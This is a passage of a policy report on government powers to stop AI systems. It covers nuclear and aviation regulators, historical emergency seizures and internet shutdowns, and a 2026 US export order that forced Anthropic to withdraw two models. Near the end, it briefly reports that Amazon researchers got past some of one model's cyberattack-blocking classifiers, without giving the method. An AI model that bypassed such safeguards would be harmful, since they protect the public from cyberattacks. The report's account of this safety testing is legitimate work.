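In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than usual, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Outside safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. The reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in 1966 that injured nobody.

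The AEC tried to solve the conflict internally. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, and two years later it moved them to a different building. But the same commissioners still ran both sides, and critics kept accusing the agency of weak safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the NRC and a separate research agency opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

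The AEC put nuclear growth first even though it owned no shares in reactor companies, which suggests that a mission to win a technological race can bias a regulator as much as money can. AI policy would still have that bias if the government gave up its shares. But the Commerce Department now has both sources of bias, since it promotes the American chip industry, owns part of Intel and issues the licences for chip exports.

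### Keeping the owner and the regulator apart

Governments can reduce the conflict by giving the shares to an independent fund, much as the Federal Reserve gave its AIG stake to three trustees. The fund would decide how to vote and when to sell, and the officials with the shutdown power would neither manage its money nor depend on it for their budget. Holland's results give this design some support, since investors trusted financial arms of government more than political ones. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who otherwise opposes government stakes, told the Kent Clark Center that an independent fund invested across the market, like Norway's, might be acceptable.

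A fund's formal independence may not last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was meant to be independent of the White House, but President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. A president could put similar pressure on a fund's trustees. Independence is also a drawback for people who wanted ownership to improve safety, because a fund that stays out of policy will not restrain a developer.

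Bernie Sanders's commission would be more active. Its goals include both public safety and "financial solvency", so the commissioners would face a mild version of the AEC's conflict whenever a safety measure threatened the fund's value. They would not hold the shutdown power, so the conflict would be less severe than if a single agency did everything.

Tech Policy Press proposes that any public stake come with a rule against special treatment: no immunity from competition law, no waiver of liability, no preference in government purchasing and no protection from safety regulation. Such a rule is easier to enforce when the public knows what the government owns. Fortune notes that the government's stakes in private companies, such as Vulcan Elements and xLight, do not currently appear in any public securities filings.

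The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also recommends openness and shielding boards from political interference. It adds that an ordinary agency is usually better than a company for pursuing a purely public goal. Sanders and Schneier reach a similar conclusion about AI. They would tax the developers and use public money to build a competing model, like Switzerland's Apertus, which publicly funded researchers trained on a public supercomputer. They concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, so for now it could put little pressure on those companies.

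Lincicome wants Congress to set firm terms for selling the existing stakes. Gans would allow new stakes but limit their size and require the government to pay at least what the shares would be worth if the government owned none. A government could then gain nothing by threatening a company to get a lower price. The rule would also forbid giving the government a 5% stake for free, as Altman reportedly suggested.

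## What emergency powers over critical industries did governments already have?

Governments that needed to control a company in an emergency have usually relied on legal powers rather than shareholdings. Most of these powers are much older than AI, but officials who had to stop an AI system before new laws passed would turn to them first.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

A congressional resolution of 16 July 1918 allowed President Woodrow Wilson to take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system if he thought national security or defence required it. The power would last until the peace treaty took effect. In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo (2013) find that no emergency existed at the time, and that Wilson had assured Congress he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. Six days after signing the resolution, Wilson announced in *A Proclamation* (1918)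 that he was taking over every telegraph and telephone system in the country.

Wilson put his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. Burleson had wanted public ownership of the telephones for years, but the Post Office did not know how to run them. He therefore left the companies' managers in place and later handed operations to a board of industry executives. His contract with AT&T guaranteed the company's dividend and made the government responsible for the losses.

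Burleson used his wartime power for purposes that had little to do with the war. He believed in a single national telephone system and approved 34 mergers between competing companies. Rates rose by roughly $50 million under his control. In March 1919, four months after the armistice, he removed the Commercial Cable Company's directors and officers from control and put someone else in charge after the company refused to combine its undersea cables with Western Union's.

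Several states won injunctions against the higher local rates, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions by eight votes to one. Political pressure soon ended the takeover. Customers resented the rates, unions had found the government a tougher employer than the companies, and AT&T wanted its property back. The government returned the systems at the end of July and paid the companies about $13 million to cover their losses.

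A government that seized an AI developer would probably also depend on the company's engineers, even to switch a model off safely. The seizure would also need a firmer end date than Wilson's. Wilson's power lasted until a treaty took effect, so Burleson could keep reorganising the industry after the fighting stopped.

### Truman and the steel mills

President Harry Truman had no such resolution from Congress when he seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War. A national strike was due to begin within hours, and he feared a shortage of steel for weapons. Company presidents stayed on as managers under government orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 then allowed some seizures, but the government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

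The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize businesses to settle strikes.

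Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises his three categories of presidential power:

- **With Congress's authorisation**, express or implied, a president has the most power, because he can use his own authority and everything Congress has given him.
- **Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power**, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events.
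- **Against the express or implied will of Congress**, he has the least power and can rely only on whatever authority the Constitution gives him that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

If a president ordered a company to switch off an AI model without citing a statute, the order would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither passed the AI Kill Switch Act nor forbidden such orders. A court would then consider how urgent the danger was. The president would have a much stronger case during an attack than with a forecast of future harm.

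Government lawyers would therefore look for an existing statute, even one that fitted badly, to claim Congress's authorisation. The company's lawyers would try to show that Congress had dealt with the problem and chosen other methods, as it had with strikes. Supporters of a shutdown law risk weakening a later president's position, because if Congress rejected the power, a president who used it anyway would have a weaker case than if Congress had never considered it. The *Youngstown* majority counted Congress's 1947 rejection against Truman.

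Truman lost, but his government held the mills for nearly all of the 55 days before the ruling. A district judge ordered the government to stop on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. An AI company that had to keep a model offline for 55 days could lose many of its customers to competitors. It might not get compensation either. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money when officials took their property unlawfully.

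### Closing communications under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified in the U.S. Code as *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, lets a president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. A president can close wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war, and that power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

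Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, just after the United States entered the Second World War. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) explained that the armed forces might need a line at once, and that the country had several thousand independent telephone companies to negotiate with. The committee said no agency planned a general takeover of the networks.

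JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) argues that section 706 gives presidents unchecked power over communications. This is mostly right. The statute does not define "threat of war" or "national emergency". It allows Congress to end the power over wire communications by a resolution that the president cannot veto, but the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in 1983, so that check probably no longer works. The article also says that no president has ever invoked section 706. This appears to be wrong, since the notes in the U.S. Code list an executive order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations.

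Mobile and satellite links use radio, so a president could close them in any proclaimed national emergency. To close the fibre-optic cables into a data centre, the president would need at least a threat of war. Closing the cables would cut users off from a model, but neither clause mentions computers, so a president would need a very broad reading of "facility or station for wire communication" to order the operator to stop the model itself.

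The compensation clause requires payment when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it closes one, so the owner of a closed network would have to argue that the Constitution required payment. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Its managers could also face up to a year in prison, which might deter them more than the fine.

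It is also unclear whether the section allows milder measures. An early Justice Department opinion held that a president who could take over a radio station could instead stop it from sending particular messages. In 2010 a Senate committee doubted that a president could order a network company to block one piece of malicious code, even though he could shut down its whole network.

### The "internet kill switch" bill

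That committee was considering a bill by Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper to fill this gap. According to the committee's report, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the bill would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency if an attack on critical systems was under way or imminent. A new centre in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the systems' owners to protect them.

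The bill covered only systems whose failure would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The department judged this by a combination of factors, such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths or $25 billion of economic damage in the first year. Any order had to be the least disruptive one that would work, and would expire after 30 days unless the president renewed it. Owners could propose an equally effective alternative, and the government could not take over their networks. EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) recounts that, after critics called the plan an "internet kill switch", the committee added more limits, including a requirement that Congress approve any emergency longer than 120 days.

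CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that the powers "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems". The critics had a point, because the least disruptive response to a serious attack might well be to disconnect something.

In a fact sheet, *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), Lieberman and Collins replied that section 706 already gave presidents "nearly unchecked authority" to close networks. They argued that their bill would make a president much less likely to use that authority. But the bill would have added a narrow power while leaving section 706 in force.

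The full Senate never voted on the 2010 bill. A 2011 version, which stated that no official could shut down the internet, also failed. Later attempts to restrict section 706 have not become law either. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* mentions one by Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group. The United States therefore still has the vague wartime power, without the time limits and duties to notify Congress in the 2010 bill.

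### Procedure 303 and mobile service

Officials can also ask phone companies to cut mobile service in a particular area. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut service in several road tunnels without warning the public. Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) calls that shutdown "a government-acknowledged mess". It led the federal government to approve Standard Operating Procedure 303 in March 2006 to make such shutdowns more orderly.

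The D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015) describes the US procedure for shutting down mobile phone service in an emergency. A state's homeland security adviser or a federal homeland security official decides that an area should lose service, for example because a phone could set off a bomb. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks a set list of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary and notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores service. No judge is involved, and the government calls the procedure voluntary, though few companies would want to refuse a request prompted by a bomb threat.

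The London bombers set off their bombs by hand, not with mobile phones as the court wrote, so a shutdown would not have prevented the attack that inspired the procedure. Insurgents have used radio-controlled bombs in Iraq and elsewhere, but a shutdown also stops people near a bomb from calling for help.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of Procedure 303 in July 2012. EPIC became interested after San Francisco's BART rail system cut mobile service in four stations for three hours in August 2011 because of a planned protest. The department first answered that it could find no such document. It later found the procedure but released almost none of it, and EPIC sued.

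A district judge ordered the department to release the procedure in 2013. The appeals court reversed the order in 2015, accepting that criminals who knew the verification steps could impersonate officials and interfere with a shutdown. The department then released a little more, and Kenner (2017) reports that the judge required nothing further. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

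A forged shutdown order for an AI service could also do a lot of damage, so any such system needs secret codes or another reliable way to check who is giving the order. The risk of forgery is a much weaker reason to hide the questions officials must answer before they order a shutdown. If those questions are secret, the public cannot judge whether a protest might count as an emergency.

### Grounding aircraft and shutting down reactors

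Safety regulators stop dangerous machines far more often than presidents close networks, and with much less controversy. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of that type until mechanics had inspected them. Airlines began flying them again about three weeks later.

On 11 September 2001 the FAA stopped almost all civilian flights in the United States. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so safely. He could act without asking the president because pilots already had to obey air traffic control and knew how to carry out the instruction.

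The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar powers over power plants. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down after learning of an error in calculations of whether their pipes would withstand an earthquake. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff.

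Regulators can issue these orders quickly partly because an airline or power company needs a licence to operate. The regulator suspends a licence that the company accepted with conditions, so it does not have to seize anything or prove that a war has begun, and it normally pays no compensation. The company can challenge the order but usually has to obey in the meantime.

Technical standards set in advance settle much of what officials and a company would otherwise have to argue about during an emergency, including what counts as dangerous. A nuclear reactor's licence lists the safety equipment that must be working and sets how long the operator may run without it. If a backup pump fails and the operator can't repair it in time, the operator must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order. The standards also specify what the operator must fix before restarting.

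After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the German government had the country's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months, although nobody had found a new fault in them. The energy company RWE challenged the order for its Biblis plant, and in 2013 a court in Hesse ruled it unlawful. The authorities had not given RWE a proper hearing or shown a danger that justified the closure. The order was not based on any breach of RWE's licence.

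Even a regulator with clear powers may be slow to use them. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the model's second fatal crash in five months. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next day after new evidence linked the two crashes. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months.

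The United States has no comparable licence for frontier AI models, and engineers have not agreed on which measurement should trigger a model's shutdown, the way a pump failure triggers a reactor's. Regulators would have to settle on such measurements before ordering a model to stop could be as routine as grounding an aircraft.

### Telling a company what to do

The Defense Production Act lost its seizure powers in 1953, but the president can still use it to decide which orders a company fills first. In March 2020, when hospitals feared a shortage of ventilators, Trump invoked it against General Motors. The government then gave the company a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines. General Motors had already started preparing to make ventilators with a smaller company, so it is hard to tell how much the order achieved. A company that puts a government order first receives the contract price,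 and its other customers cannot win damages for the resulting delays.

A president could use the Defense Production Act to give the armed forces priority for chips or computing time. Using it to stop an AI system would be harder, although Commerce Department rules under the Act let officials tell a company to stop making something or using a facility. The Act exists to supply national defence. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and a dangerous chatbot is neither. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which made developers report safety tests, used a different part of the Act that lets the government collect information.

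Australia has a power better suited to AI infrastructure. Since 2021, its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has let the government direct the owners of important assets, including some data centres, during a serious cyber incident. The home affairs minister must first conclude that the incident threatens Australia's stability, defence or security, and that no other regulatory system could respond effectively. The company must also be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. An official can then tell the company to do something or stop doing it, if the order is proportionate and technically feasible. Each authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

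If directions would not work, the minister can, with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister, let the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, intervene directly in the company's computers. Microsoft objected to this power, arguing that government staff who did not understand a network could make an incident worse. In 2024 parliament extended the power to give directions, but not the power to intervene directly, to incidents other than cyberattacks. The power to give directions might now cover an AI system that caused serious harm without hacking anything, if it ran on a listed asset.

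### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods that had never been used before. For up to a year, he could block Nexperia from moving assets, dismissing executives or making other important decisions. He said he feared that its managers would transfer technology and production out of Europe. He did not take any shares or stop any factory.

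Nexperia's European executives had meanwhile gone to court over their chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. They accused him of making Nexperia buy far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned. In early October, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and put an independent administrator in charge of nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia.

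China retaliated on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, so using a law meant to keep goods available contributed to a shortage. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its European output to China for packaging, and the ban quickly affected carmakers. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

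China began to allow some exports in November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th. The shortage continued because Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were by then in open conflict and the European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. The court was deciding whether Nexperia had been badly managed, so its ruling did not settle whether Karremans had used the 1952 law properly.

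Dutch law gave Karremans control of decisions at the head office in Nijmegen, but it gave him no more power over the factory in Dongguan than Britain's shares in Anglo-Persian had given Britain over the Iranian oilfields.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone takeover, 1918 | Wartime need for security or defence | President | Until the peace treaty took effect | Courts, which upheld it | President set the sum; an owner who disagreed got 75% and could sue for more |
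| US steel seizure, 1952 | Strike during a war, with no statute | President | None | Supreme Court ended it after 55 days | Uncertain |
| Section 706, wires | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Six months after the war or threat ends | No special procedure | For use or control, but not for closure |
| 2010 US cyber bill (never passed) | Actual or imminent attack on a critical system | President, then a homeland security centre | 30 days, renewable; Congress must approve more than 120 | Notice to Congress | No general payment; protection from some lawsuits |
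| Procedure 303 | Critical emergency, such as a radio-controlled bomb | State adviser or federal homeland security official | None published | None published | None published |
| US aircraft grounding | Safety emergency | FAA | Until the aircraft meets the FAA's conditions | Federal appeals court | Normally none |
| US reactor shutdown | Risk to public health or safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Until the commission allows a restart | Hearing at the commission, then the courts | Normally none |
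| Defense Production Act | National defence need | President or a department | Set by the order; Congress must renew the Act | Federal courts | Contract price |
| Australian directions | Serious incident that the company can't or won't handle | Home affairs minister | 20 days for each authorisation | Limited court review | Only if the order amounts to taking property |
| Dutch order to Nexperia | Threat to the supply of essential goods | Economy minister | One year | Administrative courts | None announced |

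## What does the record of internet shutdowns show?

Governments have seldom ordered a company to stop an AI system, but they often order internet shutdowns, which deliberately cut or severely slow internet or mobile service. Shutdowns used to be rare, but *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes them as a routine response to political tension. They provide a lot of evidence about how officials use an emergency power over a technology that millions of people depend on.

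### How officials cut people off

Officials usually order telecommunications companies to carry out a shutdown, because the companies run the equipment. Each network announces which blocks of internet addresses it can reach, and other networks use these announcements to route traffic. If an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world no longer has a route to its customers. The announcements are public, so researchers can see the withdrawal almost immediately.

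An operator can also leave the announcements in place and have its equipment discard the data. This is harder to detect because the network still looks connected. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues found in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* that Libya used both methods in early 2011. It apparently tested the second for about 90 minutes, a few hours before its first full cut.

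Throttling slows a connection until it is nearly useless. Togo did this from 9 am to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, according to *Rising repression meets global resistance*, the annual report of the campaign group Access Now (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). A government can also block particular services, as Nepal did with 26 social media and messaging platforms in September 2025, according to UN Geneva (2026). Some people get round these measures with satellite internet, so governments and armed forces have begun jamming the signals and seizing the terminals.

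### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt's government relied on three articles of a 2003 telecommunications law, which Ramadan (2018) explains in *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution*. Article 1 defines national security so broadly that it includes the affairs of the presidency and the interior ministry. Article 64 makes operators pay for the equipment that security agencies need on their networks. Article 67 puts networks and their staff under state control during disasters, military mobilisation and "any other situations related to national security".

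According to the Global Network Initiative's *CLFR*, a guide to communications laws, the government decides what counts as national security, and the regulator can suspend the licence of an operator that disobeys an order. No judge has to approve the order. Even the vague section 706 in the United States requires the president to proclaim a war or an emergency first.

The government had also practised. In April 2008, during a strike by textile workers, it set up an "emergency room" where security officials worked with the mobile companies. In October 2010 it rehearsed cutting off a single city or the whole country. The shutdown itself went as follows, in local time:

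- **20 January:** A committee of ministers under Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif agreed to cut communications if necessary and left the timing to the interior minister, Habib al-Adly.
- **23 January:** Security officials summoned the mobile companies and told them to expect a suspension.
- **25 January:** On the first day of mass protests, the companies cut mobile service around Tahrir Square in Cairo.
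- **28 January:** Shortly after midnight, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,900 or so blocks of internet addresses vanished from global routing within 20 minutes. Later that day, officials telephoned orders to cut mobile service in Cairo, Alexandria, Suez and elsewhere.
- **31 January:** The government cut off Noor, a provider it had spared until then, probably because Noor served the stock exchange and large banks.
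- **2 February:** Most of the routes came back in under half an hour, starting at about 11:30 am.

Egypt cut off internet access quickly because a few companies carried the country's international traffic, and most of the undersea cables led to one state-controlled exchange in Cairo.

Vodafone obeyed the order to suspend service in Tahrir Square after checking that its two competitors had received the same one. Hatem Dweidar, the head of Vodafone Egypt, said the companies had no choice because the authorities could have cut the service themselves, according to Egypt Independent's *Vodafone “given orders to suspend service 2 days before 25 January protests”*. The companies asked the government to explain the decision publicly, but it let them take the blame. IHRB, an institute that studies business and human rights, thought Vodafone should at least have asked for written instructions and a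 reason.

The shutdown did not stop the protests, and Dainotti and colleagues think it may even have brought more people into the streets. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The shutdown also prevented people from calling for help. Ramadan describes the death of Ahmed Abdel Rahim, an 18-year-old whom police shot in the chest on 28 January. His friends could not call an ambulance, and he bled for an hour and a half before they got him to a hospital.

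In May 2011 an administrative court fined Mubarak, Nazif and al-Adly about $91 million for the damage to the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet* (2011). The court held that the shutdown had protected the regime rather than the country. It cleared the companies, which risked losing their permits if they refused to comply. But in 2018, when a former general was president, a higher court annulled the fines and found the shutdown to be in the "public interest", according to Egypt Independent's *Supreme Court clears Mubarak, Adly, Nazif over communications blackout during 2011 revolt*.

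### How often it happens, and why

Rosson and Anthonio documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11, together about two thirds of the total. Some shutdowns were imposed from outside the affected country. Ukraine, for instance, imposed two of those in Russia.

These numbers are only a rough guide. They include blocks on single platforms as well as nationwide blackouts. Iraq is counted as having seven shutdowns, but six of them covered exam periods in which the government cut the whole country off 36 times. Russia's figure may be far too low, because Access Now has received reports of hundreds to thousands of disruptions there since May 2025.

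A count also doesn't measure how long people are offline. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) ranks India first by number of shutdowns, but nearly all of India's are regional. The Internet Society ranks China first by days because of one very long shutdown. Shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year, according to Rosson and Anthonio's *Deliberately forgotten* (2026), and 75 of those in force in 2025 continued into 2026.

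Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Elections accounted for 12 and school or university exams for 11. When governments gave a reason for shutdowns during protests, they generally cited national security or public safety. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests.

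Some governments have disconnected their whole country from the internet to stop cheating in exams. This is absurd, but it is useful evidence that when officials can use a power easily, they tend to use it on problems that are nowhere near emergencies.

### Iran in 2026

Iran has cut off its population repeatedly since 2019, and its methods have improved.

| Start | Length | Main method |
|---|---|---|
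| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawal of many routes |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Nightly cuts to mobile service |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering that removed about 90% of international traffic |
| 8 January 2026 | 17 days | Discarding data at the national gateway |
| 1 March 2026 | 86 days | Discarding data at the national gateway |

The January shutdown came during mass protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how the authorities slowed or cut service in particular neighbourhoods and cities for more than a week before it. On the evening of 8 January, traffic fell almost to zero in just over two hours. At first the government also cut landlines and the domestic network it had built to work without outside connections. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest. The second shutdown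 began during US and Israeli attacks on Iran.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, scanned the country from outside. The number of visible devices fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to around 10,000 at the low point of the second. Yet more than 80% of Iran's address blocks were still announced, so anyone watching only the routes would have missed both shutdowns. The domestic network kept government and other critical services running during the longer shutdown. This is probably a large part of why Iran could keep its people offline for 86 days in 2026, compared with only six in 2019.

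### What a shutdown costs

The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million in lost telecommunications and internet revenue, or $18 million a day. The estimate excluded losses to call centres, online shops and tourism businesses.

Global estimates are usually cruder. In a 2016 study for the Brookings Institution, Darrell West estimated that a year's shutdowns in 19 countries cost at least $2.4 billion. Researchers make this kind of estimate by multiplying a country's daily output by the internet's share of the economy and the number of days offline. If a country produces $1 billion a day and the internet accounts for 5% of that, a one-day national shutdown costs $50 million. For a regional shutdown, they multiply the national figure by the region's share of the population or economy.

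The result is only as accurate as the 5% figure, which is often a guess in poorer countries. The method counts a purchase delayed by a day as a loss, but leaves out the losses when a factory stops because it can't reach a supplier. It also leaves out the harm when people can't call an ambulance. In wartime Iran, nobody could cleanly separate the cost of the shutdown from the cost of the bombing.

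Vodafone said in September 2026 that the financial cost of shutdowns had risen markedly over the past decade and that they often failed to achieve what governments wanted. Vodafone has an interest in saying this because it loses revenue whenever a government cuts its service, but research on violence gives some support to the claim that shutdowns often fail.

### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

The best argument for a shutdown is that rumours can lead to killings. In 2018, mobs in India murdered people after false messages about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Officials who cut the internet in a tense district hope to stop such messages and make it harder for rioters to organise.

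In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak used daily data on protests and shutdowns across Indian states in 2016 to compare how protests developed with and without a shutdown. Violent protests tended to escalate when the internet was off, while the effect on peaceful ones was unclear. He argues that peaceful marches need far more coordination than riots, so a shutdown hinders peaceful protesters more than rioters.

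In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages. Because lists of victims are incomplete, she used the overlap between several lists to estimate how many deaths were on none of them. The government killed more people during outages, especially where its forces were fighting armed opponents. This pattern is consistent with the government cutting communications as part of its offensives.

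Leaving the internet on did not make Syrians safe either. In a 2020 study, Gohdes used machine learning to classify more than 60,000 records of government killings as targeted or indiscriminate. A larger share were targeted where people had better internet access, probably because the government could use the network to find its opponents.

Neither author could assign shutdowns at random. Officials tend to cut the internet when they already expect trouble, so violence might have risen in Rydzak's cases even without a shutdown. In Syria, the same commanders may have planned both the outage and the attack, in which case the outage may not have caused any deaths. Shutdowns also disrupt the news reports and witness accounts that researchers count. If reports of violence go missing during a shutdown, the true increase is larger than the measured one. But peaceful protests are even easier to miss,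 which could make protest look more violent than it was.

A successful shutdown might also leave little trace in the data, because a riot it prevented would not appear there. So the studies don't prove that shutdowns always make violence worse. But given their findings, the burden of proof is on governments, which have produced very little evidence that shutdowns save lives.

### India's rules and the Supreme Court

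Until 2017, local magistrates in India often ordered shutdowns under a colonial-era power to prevent public disorder. The 2017 suspension rules moved the decision to the most senior home affairs official of the national or a state government. In urgent cases another senior official could act, but needed confirmation within 24 hours. Every order had to give reasons, and a committee made up only of other government officials had to review it within five working days.

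In August 2019 the Indian government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off nearly all communications there. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, went to the Supreme Court because her newspaper could not operate. Courts have rarely examined shutdowns as a human rights question (Barata 2024, *Internet Shutdowns in International Law*), so the Court's judgment in her case, issued on 10 January 2020, has been influential well beyond India.

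The court held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, though it did not declare a right to internet access. Under the ruling, an indefinite shutdown is unlawful. The government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them, and the committee must keep reviewing any shutdown that continues.

A shutdown must also be proportionate. It must have a legitimate aim and be capable of achieving it, there must be no adequate but less restrictive alternative, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. WhatsApp's response to the 2018 murders shows what a less restrictive alternative might look like. The company limited how many chats an Indian user could forward a message to at once, which slowed rumours without cutting off anybody's phone. A government that wanted to disconnect a district over WhatsApp rumours would have to explain why a measure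 like that was not enough.

The judges told the authorities to review their own orders rather than applying this test to Kashmir themselves. Kashmir did not get high-speed mobile internet back until February 2021.

Compliance elsewhere has been poor. Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation found that 18 states shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them had not published their orders. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that the national government kept no central record of shutdowns, so it had little way of knowing whether they worked. A 2020 amendment limited each order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when the first expires. Manipur used successive short orders to keep mobile internet off for most of May to December 2023. New rules in 2024 wrote the duty to publish orders into law, but India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025.

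### How far the comparison goes

An internet shutdown cuts off a whole population, while an order against one AI model may stop only one company's product. The product's users can still call an ambulance, read the news, organise a protest and probably switch to another model. The reasons may also differ. Egypt's government wanted to stop people from talking to one another, but an official might stop an AI system because it is breaking into other companies' computers, and the research on riots and killings does not apply to that case.

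AI shutdowns become more like internet shutdowns as people come to depend on AI. If hospitals, emergency dispatchers and small businesses rely on a few hosted models, shutting down those models could do some of the same damage as cutting the network. Officials would want exemptions, as Egypt's did for the stock exchange. They might also keep their own access while the public lost it, much as Iran's domestic network kept government services running, and would then feel less pressure to end the shutdown.

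Partial measures may be the hardest to notice. In early January 2026, Iranians' phones appeared connected but would not load anything. If a government secretly ordered a developer to slow its model down or block certain uses, customers might blame an ordinary fault. Unlike researchers who study internet shutdowns, they would have no public routing data to check. The Indian court's publication rule would help if officials obeyed it.

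## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By late Friday night it had withdrawn both from every customer to comply with the Commerce Department's export control directive.

### From launch to recall

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models are the same system with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

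Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. Amazon had mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and competes with it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The think tank CEPA reports that Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to comply.

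The order applied to foreigners abroad and to those inside the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models kept running.

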